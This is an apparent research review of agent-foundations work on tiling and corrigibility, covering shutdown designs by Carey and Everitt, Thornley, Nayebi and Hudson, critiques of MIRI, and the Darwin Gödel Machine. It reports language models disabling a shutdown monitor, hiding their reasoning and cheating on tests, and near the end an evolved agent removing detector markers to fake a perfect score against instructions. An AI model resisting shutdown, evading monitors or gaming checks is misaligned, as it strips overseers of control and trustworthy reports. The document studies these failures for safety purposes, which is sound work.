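Demski and his co-authors suggest two further requirements. First, the expectation of A + B should equal the expectation of A plus the expectation of B. Second, following a suggestion by Soto, an agent that believes a general law should also believe each of its instances, however long the sentence. This would extend what the agent knows about its actions from small sentences to large ones. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would support a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0, but they have not proved one.

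### Actions that may damage the agent

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), removes the special category of self-modifying actions. Instead, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its computation, which is closer to how an embedded agent would have to view its actions. For example, the water program might open a valve that floods the room where its computer stands, even if the action is not meant to change its code. Demski regarded the result as an incremental improvement.

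According to notes posted under the name abramdemski (2025), Garrabrant suggested at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University that communication between instances of a UDT agent could strengthen the theorems. This might help in the button game, because the agent in round two would no longer have to guess what it did in round one. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he restarted the formal version several times, partly as an experiment in working with the AI model Claude 4.

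### Letting the errors shrink

*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026), a note on a personal research site, replaces the exact assumptions of Theorem 3 with approximate ones. If the agent values its own unknown later choice at most ε below what Faith in Joint Argmax requires, then no self-modification looks more than ε better than the best ordinary action. In the tank example, the shortfall and the patch's apparent advantage are both 15.

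Errors in the other two assumptions about self-knowledge add up in the same way. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the apparent advantage of any self-modification is at most

ε(value) + ε(coordination) + ε(procedure),

where the last two terms depend on how likely the agent thinks it is that Action Coordination or its belief about its own rule fails. This result is correct and useful, because it shows that small mistakes do not grow as they pass through the proof.

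The note then uses the theory of bounded inductive rationality to try to show that the errors vanish as the agent learns. These later theorems are much less convincing. Most of them assume that the best action in each situation is not a self-modification, which is nearly the conclusion, and all that remains is to prove that the agent's estimates come to reflect this. One step also requires certain events to have positive probability, but the proofs apply that step to actions the agent never takes.

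*Tiling Without Omniscience* presents its learning conditions as both necessary and sufficient for tiling. But its argument for necessity shows only that, without them, an upper limit on the agent's preference for self-modification need not shrink, and the preference could still be zero even then.

A theorem near the end does not assume that the best action is ordinary. It requires stable rewards and an agent that tries every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. By fairness, a patch that fixes Friday's response is worth the same as some combination the agent has already tried. The agent's average results approach those of the best combination, so a patch offers no average advantage in the long run. The agent learns this without carrying out an irreversible rewrite.

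The proof doesn't adequately justify the step from the patch's true value to the agent's estimate of it. An agent that never installs the patch gets no direct evidence about it and could overrate it forever, like the agent that never tried the $10 note. The argument works if we also assume that the agent's own estimates respect fairness.

The result would still be a poor guarantee for an agent running a water supply, because the agent has to try every combination repeatedly, including disastrous ones. The theorem also concerns an average over all rounds, so the agent could prefer a rewrite on rare occasions, and one permanent rewrite could remove whatever the designers wanted to preserve.

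### Who has to trust whom

Demski and his co-authors see four uses for such theorems. The most direct is trust between an AI and its successors, which would help designers preserve a safety property through many rewrites. The theorems would apply equally to preserving a mistaken utility function, so they are useful for safety only if the preserved property is worth keeping.

One reader of Demski's plans doubted that full self-modification was the right case to study. The reader suggested keeping the learning algorithm fixed and letting only what it learns become powerful, which might make guarantees easier to obtain. Demski asked how designers could be confident that such a system was not rewriting itself in some other way. A learning algorithm that nobody understands might produce agents inside the system with their own views on self-improvement, and a proof of what the algorithm eventually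 converges to could come too late. The reader replied that a good guarantee would have to limit those internal agents too.

The reader's proposal would reduce what has to tile, and it resembles ordinary machine learning more than an agent that edits its own policy does. But it needs an argument that nothing the system learns can bypass the fixed part. The tiling theorems don't provide one, because they assume the agent's decision rule is already known.

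Tiling can also serve as a test of rationality for agents in general. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action would cause, recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent that follows the theory would prefer to rewrite itself before the predictor examines it, so the theory fails the test. The test depends on a good definition of a fair environment, since no decision rule would tile in an environment that punished agents for keeping their code.

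The remaining uses involve people. If an AI trusted humans in the paper's sense, it would not prefer to interfere with someone trying to modify it, which is a central part of corrigibility. But the theorems describe an agent that trusts later decisions made with its own prior and utility function. People don't share the AI's prior or utility function, and a confident AI might think their decisions much worse than its own.

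Demski considers human trust in AI perhaps the most important version of the tiling problem. This version asks whether people who build an AI to a particular design will have reason to wish it were different. Their trust must also have the right basis, since a very persuasive AI could win people's confidence without deserving it. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski looks for a general notion of good reasoning that would justify relying on an AI's claims. Logical validity and coherent probabilities would be special cases of this notion.

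Abram Demski's research priorities have shifted between two profiles, both titled *Abram Demski*, from MATS, a training programme in AI safety. In the earlier profile, he plans to begin with an agent that trusts itself. In the newer one, he gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modelling what happens in leading AI companies. He uses one logical inductor to represent humanity's scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI, and asks when the first should trust the second.

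Demski and Anson Berns began to answer it in 2026, as Demski describes in *What comes with cheap math?*. They adapted a criterion from the philosophy paper *Deference Done Better*. Roughly, a person trusts an expert if, on learning that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, the person's own estimate would also be at least t.

This is enough to justify handing over a simple decision. Let X be the utility of installing a new planner minus the utility of keeping the old one, and suppose the expert installs it only when its estimate of X is at least 0. By the criterion, the person's estimate of X in those cases is also at least 0. So the person expects letting the expert decide to be at least as good as always keeping the old planner, and doesn't have to predict what the expert will choose.

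A logical inductor already has approximately this kind of trust in its own later prices. The new work concerns trust in a different inductor, which the 2016 theorem did not cover. Berns concentrated on proposals that fail the criterion and Demski on ones that meet it. They worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote proofs for the checker Lean. Several times, Demski found large gaps between the English statement of a result and what Lean had verified. He also noted that Lean cannot check whether a model of the world is good, and that it is easy to get the theorem one wants by adding assumptions.

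The model omits self-fulfilling predictions and updatelessness. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so they would still have a reason to rewrite themselves before meeting a predictor. The model also addresses only whether an AI has the right objective to learn from, not whether training produces a system that pursues it.

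## New theorems and designs for shutdown, 2023–2026

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defined control as a joint property of an agent and the person who oversees it, because a shutdown button protects people only if someone presses it at the right time. An agent could obey every command and still escape correction by misleading its operators or by making its own shutdown disastrous.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

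In their model, the agent acts, a human decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent acts again. The outcome has some utility for the human, with 0 as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience.* If the human requests a shutdown, the agent shuts down, along with any agents it has created.
- *Vigilance.* The agent acts in such a way that the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, stopping has a higher expected utility than continuing.
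- *Caution.* Shutting the agent down at the human's decision point always has an expected utility of at least 0.

Without caution, the water program could rebuild the pumps so that the city floods if the program stops. A vigilant engineer would then have to leave it running.

An agent that meets all three conditions benefits the human on average. If continuing is worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and it does. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which has an expected utility of at least 0.

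These conditions describe behaviour, so a tester doesn't need to know the agent's motives. They are also looser than the 2015 requirements, which ruled out manipulation altogether. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human might still be right to leave it on.

Carey and Everitt also considered agents that shut down whenever they should, whether or not anyone asks. For example, some users might enjoy a chatbot while others would be better off without it. The chatbot could trick each user into giving the wrong instruction, work out what they really want, and do the opposite of what they said. Every user would get the right result, but the chatbot would fail them if they came to care only about being obeyed. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent must be obedient and ensure vigilance if it is to be guaranteed to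 remain at least as good for people as a shutdown through every change of mind that leaves them vigilant. This is a reason to want obedience even from an agent that already knows what people want.

The definitions also helped to compare designs. Under utility indifference, the water program installed a new planner that ignored the button, because the correction to its utility cancelled any penalty for ignoring it. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has no such correction. The agent calculates its normal utility as if something outside its control left the button unpressed, then its shutdown utility as if something outside its control pressed the button, and adds the two. With the figures used earlier, the disobedient planner scores 100 − 1,000 = −900 and the obedient one 99.99 + 0 = 99.99, so the program installs the obedient planner.

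The program also gains nothing from an arm that presses the button after bad news, because it evaluates both cases whatever the arm does. But causal indifference gives it no incentive to keep the engineers well informed. The designers must still decide how much normal utility the program should give up for a reliable shutdown, since a larger penalty makes it give up more.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises any chosen utility function subject to the three conditions, so it satisfies them by definition. But two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, refer to the human's true utility. As Carey and Everitt acknowledged, designers who could write that utility down could simply tell the agent to maximise it. They suggested approximations, such as penalties for irreversible effects and AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, but gave no practical way to meet the conditions they had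 clearly defined.

### When an agent will tamper with its button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked which ordinary features of an agent lead it to interfere with a shutdown button. Suppose the water program can again leave its button alone, lower the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, or raise it to 0.9. Thornley proved that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will reliably try to cause it, if the agent meets six conditions:

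- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.
- Moving probability between outcomes it considers equally good makes no difference to it.
- It predicts what would happen at the next step and judges its present actions accordingly.
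- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

Under these conditions, the program values staying on equally whichever action led to it, and the same is true of shutting down. It therefore compares its three actions only by their chances of each outcome. If it prefers to stay on, it chooses the action that gives it a 90 per cent chance of doing so.

The argument doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack one. Preferences are complete if, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run can be short or long, with anywhere from 0 to 5 discoveries, and between runs of the same length it prefers the one with more discoveries.

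Suppose this agent considers a short run with 3 discoveries exactly as good as a long run with 2. By transitivity, it must prefer a short run with 4 to that long run, and that long run to a short run with 2. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run, at most 6 can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30. Each of those preferences may give it a reason to tamper with its button.

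An agent may even make sacrifices to prevent or cause a press of its shutdown button. A useful agent must sometimes give up a smaller gain now for a larger one later. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and considers a step with no discoveries no better than having already shut down. It will then give up the 50 facts if that lets it avoid a shutdown and discover the 101. Thornley proved more generally that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent or cause a press.

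Designers could try to train the agent to dislike tampering, which would violate the sixth condition. Thornley doubts that they could rely on this. An agent that learned not to block the button might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Even a general dislike of tampering might be too weak to stop the agent when it had an unusually good opportunity.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

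Thornley's preferred solution is to give up completeness. For example, a person may have no preference between careers in medicine and music. If they valued the two exactly equally, an extra dollar a year for the doctor would make them prefer medicine. If they still have no preference after such an improvement, they have a preferential gap between the two careers.

Thornley proposes training agents to have a preferential gap between any two runs of different lengths. Between two runs of the same length, the fact-finding agent would still prefer the one with five discoveries to the one with four, but it would have no preference between five discoveries in a short run and five thousand in a long one. This condition is called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in a run.

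POST alone doesn't determine how an agent should choose when it is unsure how long it will run. In a 2025 paper, Thornley proved that POST and some further conditions lead an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose the water program can start work or first jam the button:

| First action | Utility if it stops early | Utility if it runs all week | Chance of stopping early |
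|---|---|---|---|
| Start work | 40 | 100 | 50% |
| Jam the button | 35 | 95 | 10% |

An ordinary maximiser of expected utility jams the button, because jamming is worth 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 95 = 89 and starting work is worth only 70. An agent that ignores the last column does not jam it, since jamming lowers its utility by 5 whether the week is short or long. It still has reason to run the pumps well, because that raises its utility in both cases.

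### Training agents to be neutral about length

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way to train such agents in gridworlds, simple games played on a board of squares. In these games, the agent collects coins before it shuts down, and can step on a button that delays the shutdown.

A reward rule called DReST gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a run of the same length. Suppose the agent plays ten rounds and chooses a short or a long run in each. The reward is 1 the first time it chooses a length, and every repeat of that length multiplies the reward by 0.9. If the agent always chooses the long run, its total reward is about 6.5. If it chooses each length five times, the total is about 8.2. An agent that cannot remember the earlier rounds does best by choosing at random, with equal probability for each length.

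The researchers use two measures. Neutrality is the unpredictability of the length *l*, in bits:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l), summed over all lengths l.

When there are two possible run lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could expect to collect in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents learned to be both neutral and useful.

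*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended DReST training to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The agents stayed neutral and useful in situations not seen in training. In tests that differed more from the training, DReST roughly halved agents' probability of influencing their own shutdown and nearly eliminated the cases in which they were most likely to do so.

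This early result is encouraging, but a neutral agent can still tamper with its shutdown button. In a game with two possible lengths, a perfectly neutral agent delays shutdown half the time if doing so has no downside. The proposal therefore depends on tampering always having some downside for the agent, and on the agent reliably avoiding that downside.

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent give up too much. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button, and only the longer game gives it time to collect both coins. A neutral agent still chooses the short game half the time. It would do the same if the long game offered a thousand coins, and its usefulness score would remain perfect because the score compares only runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.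 The loss is real, but a designer who wants an agent not to prolong its own life to collect more coins has to accept some of it.

Hudson raises the more worrying objection that these agents treat a tiny probability of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose the engineers have pressed the button, but the switch has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The water program can use its last minute to lock the valve controls so that nobody can interfere if it survives. Locking them lowers its utility from 40 to 39 if it shuts down and raises it from 100 to 150 if it does not. An ordinary maximiser would not do this, because one millionth of 50 is far less than 1. But an agent that gives both lengths equal weight compares a gain of 50 with a loss of 1, so it locks the controls.

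Thornley's 2025 paper argues that indifference to likelihood makes these agents safe, because an agent that ignores how likely each trajectory length is gains nothing by changing that likelihood. This is a good answer to the worry that the agent will fight to survive. But it doesn't solve the problem of the locked valves, because locking them doesn't change the chance of survival. The designers would need another way to stop the agent from preparing for unlikely futures at the expense of likely ones.

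*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies a related game, in which a robot can block its shutdown, cause it, or defer to a human. Non-Archimedean utilities rank some goods so far above others that no amount of the lower good makes up for any loss of the higher one. An agent with such utilities could value obedience above any amount of ordinary work.

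### Nayebi's five utilities

Nayebi proposed an approximate version of such a ranking, after a result meant to show that a single reward is not enough. The result concerns environments where shutting down gives a reward of 0 forever, some disastrous states give a positive reward, and one available action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest genuine reward.

Suppose genuine rewards are at most 10 per step and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. Without tampering, the agent can then earn at most 100. It can earn 210 by rewriting its rewards to 21 per step, so it does. It also resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than 0. Nayebi concluded that no reward function meets all five of the 2015 conditions across every environment of this type. The result is hardly surprising, since it assumes tampering is possible and yields more reward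 than anything else.

Nayebi's agent instead adds up five separate utilities, with weights that make the earlier ones dominate. The weights in this table are one choice that meets his requirements, if the smallest possible penalty for side effects is 0.5:

| Utility | What earns a high score | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval, instead of acting alone or switching itself off | −1 or 1 | 73 |
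| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | −1 to 0 | 50 |
| Truthfulness | Sending only true messages | −1 or 1 | 42 |
| Caution | Leaving a range of other goals as achievable as before | −1 to 0 | 41 |
| Task | Doing the job well | −10 to 10 | 1 |

If the water program asks for approval instead of acting alone, its deference score rises from −1 to 1, which adds 146 to its total. Asking loses it at most 84 on truthfulness, 41 on caution and 20 on the task, or 145 altogether, so asking always scores higher. Similar sums show that the program will not lie and will keep its side effects to a minimum. It considers the task only after meeting these requirements. None of these results depends on how rational the human is.

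The guarantee has the serious drawback that the best policy is to ask before *every* action, so the water program could not open a single valve by itself. Carey had made the same complaint about a robot that always deferred to its human.

It is also unclear whether separating the utilities avoids the original problem, because their weighted sum is still a single number. The basic theorem about Nayebi's agent concerns a game in which the agent can only act, wait for approval or switch off. It cannot rewrite its rewards, so the theorem does not show that the five utilities would survive the kind of tampering that defeated a single reward.

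An obedient agent can also do harm. If a task is worth −2 and a shutdown −1, but the human approves everything, the agent will ask permission and then do the task, which is worse than shutting down. Nayebi therefore also assumes vigilance and caution. Under these assumptions, Carey and Everitt's argument shows that the human benefits on average.

Real systems would have to learn the five utilities from data. Nayebi proved that the probability of a failure in a single step is at most

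(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × ε,

where ε combines the errors in learning and planning, and the Δs are the margins by which asking, telling the truth and avoiding side effects win. In the example, the margins are 1, 23 and 0.5, so an ε of 0.01 allows a failure rate of about 3 per cent. That is a demanding standard of accuracy for a sum that can vary by more than a hundred points.

The extension to many steps is much weaker. An agent might break a rule now for the sake of later rewards, so each margin has to exceed the most it could gain that way. Let γ be the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Without a cap on rewards, γ must be below 1/9, because the margin for caution is at most the fourth weight, while the possible later gain is more than eight times that weight, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ). The water program would then value the next step at less than a ninth of the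 present one. Nayebi gives a far higher limit, noting that larger weights alone cannot provide the margins when γ is 1/2 or more, and suggests capping the rewards in that case. The proof that people benefit over many steps also requires every safe step to achieve the highest possible task utility.

The many-step version covers successors by stipulating that every new agent inherits the five utilities. If an attacker changes them, no program can decide in general whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that does harm exactly when some other program finishes running. A perfect safety test would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, and Nayebi proved that a verifier can do this without seeing the agent's private data.

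### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson's method can modify almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts correction. He illustrates it with a robot that must cross a certain square to reach a target. Crossing the square sometimes triggers a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. If the robot can refuse requests, it walks straight to the target and refuses any it receives. If its designers forbid refusal, it goes to the button first. If they reward it for accepting requests, it walks back and forth over the square to trigger more of them.

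The transformation removes all three incentives:

1. *Pay the agent in advance.* As soon as the agent chooses an action, it receives the total reward that the action would be expected to bring under the original goal. It cares only about this payment, so it has no need to survive to collect anything later. However, actions that prevent a shutdown still earn a high payment.
2. *Let it refuse requests at no cost.* Any other way of preventing a shutdown that costs something is now worse than simply refusing.
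3. *Pay for each action as if the agent had refused.* It receives this payment even if it accepts, so refusing brings no advantage.
4. *Add a small bonus for accepting.*

Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour to the button costs 1, and the square triggers a request half the time. With a bonus of 0.1, the four choices are worth:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
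| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now goes straight to the target and stops if asked. The bonus is the same whether or not a request arrives, so the robot has no reason to trigger one.

Hudson proved that the method works for every goal that does not itself place value on which goal the agent has. Until someone requests a change, the agent performs as well as it would under the original goal. This assumes that the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent also accepts interruptions partway through an action. Because the agent receives its reward before it acts, it cannot increase the reward by altering its own goal.

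A further version lets the agent refuse changes to its successors as well as to itself, and adds a large penalty for creating any agent that would not accept correction. The designers must already know which actions would create such an agent, and identifying those actions is a large part of what makes successors difficult.

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the shutdown game, the transformed agent usually did what its designers wanted, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the other game, an agent picked ripe and unripe fruit, and a supervisor who saw it pick unripe fruit would change its goal. The transformed agent stayed closest to the intended behaviour. An agent given a large reward for accepting changes did nearly as well, but it passed over ripe fruit to get itself corrected.

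He also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time with the ordinary goal and 1 per cent with the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to almost none. They still cheated about 92 per cent of the time, as expected, because the method changes only how an agent responds to correction. The models could follow the description, but this doesn't show that training would instil the goal reliably.

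The transformation handles the incentive to resist shutdown better than the earlier corrections did. But like utility indifference, it gives the agent no reason to prepare for a shutdown, because the agent chooses its actions as if it will always refuse one. Hudson also notes that the agent has no reason to avoid blocking requests if it can do so without losing any utility.

The guarantee covers only requests through channels that the designers have approved. In the shutdown game, Hudson counts disabling an unapproved shutdown signal as correct behavior. This protects the agent from intruders, but the agent might also resist an engineer who had lost access to the approved channel and tried to cut the power.

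### Corrigibility as the only goal

All these designs give the agent some other task and try to keep that task from interfering with correction. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility be the agent's only goal. Such an agent would run the water supply because its operators asked it to, and would have no separate goal to protect when they changed their minds.

Harms hoped that this would also make small mistakes easier to repair. An agent that is only roughly corrigible should still want to help its operators find and fix its flaws, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal of its own has a reason to protect that goal. This argument requires the first version to be close enough to the target that the agent does help. The design also makes the agent's behaviour depend entirely on what its operators ask for, so it offers no protection against operators who want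 something harmful.

### Whether the problem is correctly stated

Thorstad argues that much of this work addresses the wrong problem. In debates about existential risk, the difficulty of shutdown is used to answer the objection that people could just switch a dangerous AI off. For that purpose, the question is whether designers can build a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, and that doesn't try to prevent such requests. Whether the agent ever touches its shutdown button doesn't matter. Thorstad drops the rule against causing a shutdown, because an agent on course for catastrophe should encourage people to stop it.

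He then asks whether anyone has shown that this narrower problem is hard. The usual argument is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. But an agent may have many goals, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them, including any concern for human welfare. So the argument also needs a premise about what such agents would value.

Evidence from existing models does not settle the matter. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested failed to comply with shutdown requests in at least one scenario, although overall non-compliance was 0.8 to 3.6 per cent, depending on the setting. Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks this falls well short of showing that models would resist when the result would be a catastrophe.

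Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's theorem is that nobody in it asks the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but change its preference when people ask it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so the agent may then expect a better outcome from shutting down. If it also cares about people's wishes, it will not be indifferent to tampering with the button after such a request, and the theorem's sixth condition fails.

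Thorstad makes a similar objection to *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that must choose between shutting down and moving to other states it never met in training. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping its rewards for shutdown and for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a function that makes shutdown a bad choice, provided the agent is patient enough. With nine such states, each function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that do not. If training makes all these functions equally likely, the agent will favour shutdown at most one time in ten.

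Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because it implies that an agent learns nothing from similar cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. An agent that has learned to honour ordinary shutdown requests might likewise honour one in an unfamiliar situation. He adds that if the risk is smaller than researchers suppose, they should hesitate to adopt designs that perform worse, such as neutral agents, to reduce it.

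Thorstad is right that the theorems leave out requests, and that they do not by themselves show that AI systems will resist being stopped before a catastrophe. But his reply to Thornley works only if the agent cares at least somewhat about what people want and understands what their request implies. A shutdown button is most needed when the designers have failed to build such an agent. Carey's robot with the typing error, for example, had no reason to stop when a human told it to. Thorstad's version of the problem also leaves out ordinary mistakes that operators would want to correct long before anyone's survival was at risk.

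## How the programme has been judged since 2018

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it had added a second kind of research to its work on agents and would keep most of the results to itself. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) describes the aim of both as "deconfusion", which Soares explained as learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 could not think clearly about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought logical induction helped in a similar way, by offering at least a clue about why people use the word "probably" in mathematics.

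The new research had begun in 2017. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting their numerical weights in small steps, because it expected any advanced AI built on the principles of current systems to be too opaque to align. It wanted engineers to write software to test its ideas, since the only way it had previously known to speed up its research was to hire a rather unusual type of mathematician. It kept the work private for fear of helping others build dangerous AI sooner.

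Soares also reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem, and he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". In a fundraising post, MIRI ranked this paper well above the recent public results it listed. But LessWrong's list of tiling research does not include such a paper, so the solution does not seem to have reached other researchers.

### From research to policy

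Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the private project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because the work was going too slowly given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive.

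This verdict did not apply to the older research on agents, which had continued in parallel. That research produced MIRI's favourite public results of 2020: Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which do not take the boundary between an agent and its environment for granted, and infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's theory of reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. MIRI was not short of money either, as Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million that year, more than the whole three-year grant of 2017.

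Still, the failure of MIRI's private project probably hurt the older research too. Theorems about exactly specified agents are most useful to people who build agents from exact specifications, and the project was MIRI's attempt to make something like that practical. Without it, anyone who wanted to use the theorems would have to apply them to neural networks, which nobody specifies exactly.

MIRI's strategy for 2024 put policy and communication ahead of research. Its main goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. In a poll in late 2023, most of its researchers estimated when AI would match people in general ability, and their median answer was nine years. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people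 should not try to align such systems until they had found a way to make themselves more intelligent.

One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run and that its experience with the theory of agents could help regulators set safety standards. A reader feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and mainly discourage people from technical work.

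In mid-2024, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but AI was advancing so fast that they had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had also considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funding. The announcement, which gives only the leadership's reasons, calls the team's work "stellar", so the decision is better evidence of how long MIRI thought the research would take than of how good the results were.

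### What supporters and critics say now

An annual survey of technical AI safety counted four publications on tiling agents in 2025 and estimated that one to ten people worked on the topic. It estimated that 100 to 200 people worked on reverse-engineering neural networks, and more than 500 on the everyday work of adjusting models' behaviour after training. The survey's compilers spent about two hours on each topic.

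Funders still support some formal theory. Kosoy's programme, which is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents and has three people according to the survey, has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two British government bodies and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). More people, perhaps 10 to 100, are trying to get AI systems to prove that their outputs meet a safety specification. This is less demanding than tiling because someone else can check each output against the specification, and the system need not prove anything about its own future reasoning.

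Some MIRI staff still defend the old programme. One, speaking personally, considers the Agent Foundations team a clear success for its time because many of its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. The same person thinks the private project was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. This defence fits the more modest arguments for the research, in which it only had to clear up confusion. The work on shutdown is the best evidence for this defence, since researchers such as Thornley, Nayebi and Hudson still start from the problem as MIRI stated it in 2015.

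Critics argue that MIRI formed its views when it expected people to write AI systems by hand, and that it never properly revised them for systems that learn from human text. Such systems might pick up human values and ways of thinking along with the language. On this view, the main question is whether a trained network resembles the agents in the theory, and answering it requires studying trained networks.

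MIRI's defenders reply that the basic difficulty never depended on the architecture. They argue that a system able to do what people most want from AI would be hard to aim at the right goals even if its designers understood every part, and that designers do not understand neural networks this well. This is a reasonable argument about the danger but a much weaker defence of the theorems, because someone who cannot find the decision rule in a network cannot check whether Demski's tiling results apply to it.

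The theory's timing matters even if the critics are wrong about its relevance. Rice and Manheim noted that Dewey's criticism implies the theory will not matter if others build advanced AI before the theory is ready. By 2024, MIRI's own leaders had come to expect roughly this.

### Self-improvement that relies on tests

In 2016, the advisors thought MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading systems are all built with deep learning. Programs that rewrite their own code exist, but they rely on tests rather than proofs.

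Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself and dropped the proofs, because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes would help. A new testing tool, for example, might be useful in one setup and confuse the agent in another. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

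1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The result is a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks. Agents that pass get 50 more, and the most promising get a further 140.
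4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents learned techniques a human programmer might use, such as replacing one passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

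Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so accepting only immediate improvements would have ruled that agent out. Zhang and colleagues found that progress suffered if they kept only the latest version, or if the original agent wrote all the changes.

No agent in this system has to trust its successor, because a separate program that the agents cannot change runs the tests and keeps the archive. The Löbian obstacle therefore never comes up, much as both Yudkowsky and the advisors had expected. But the arrangement works only as long as the agents cannot reach that program and the tests measure what people care about.

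A smaller experiment by the same researchers shows how the second condition can fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool command and its result instead of using the tool. The researchers ran the system for 150 rounds with a score for eliminating this fault. One agent reduced the fault honestly and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after two rewrites by removing the markers that the detector needed to spot the fault, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. These agents could not see the detector's code, and this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it.

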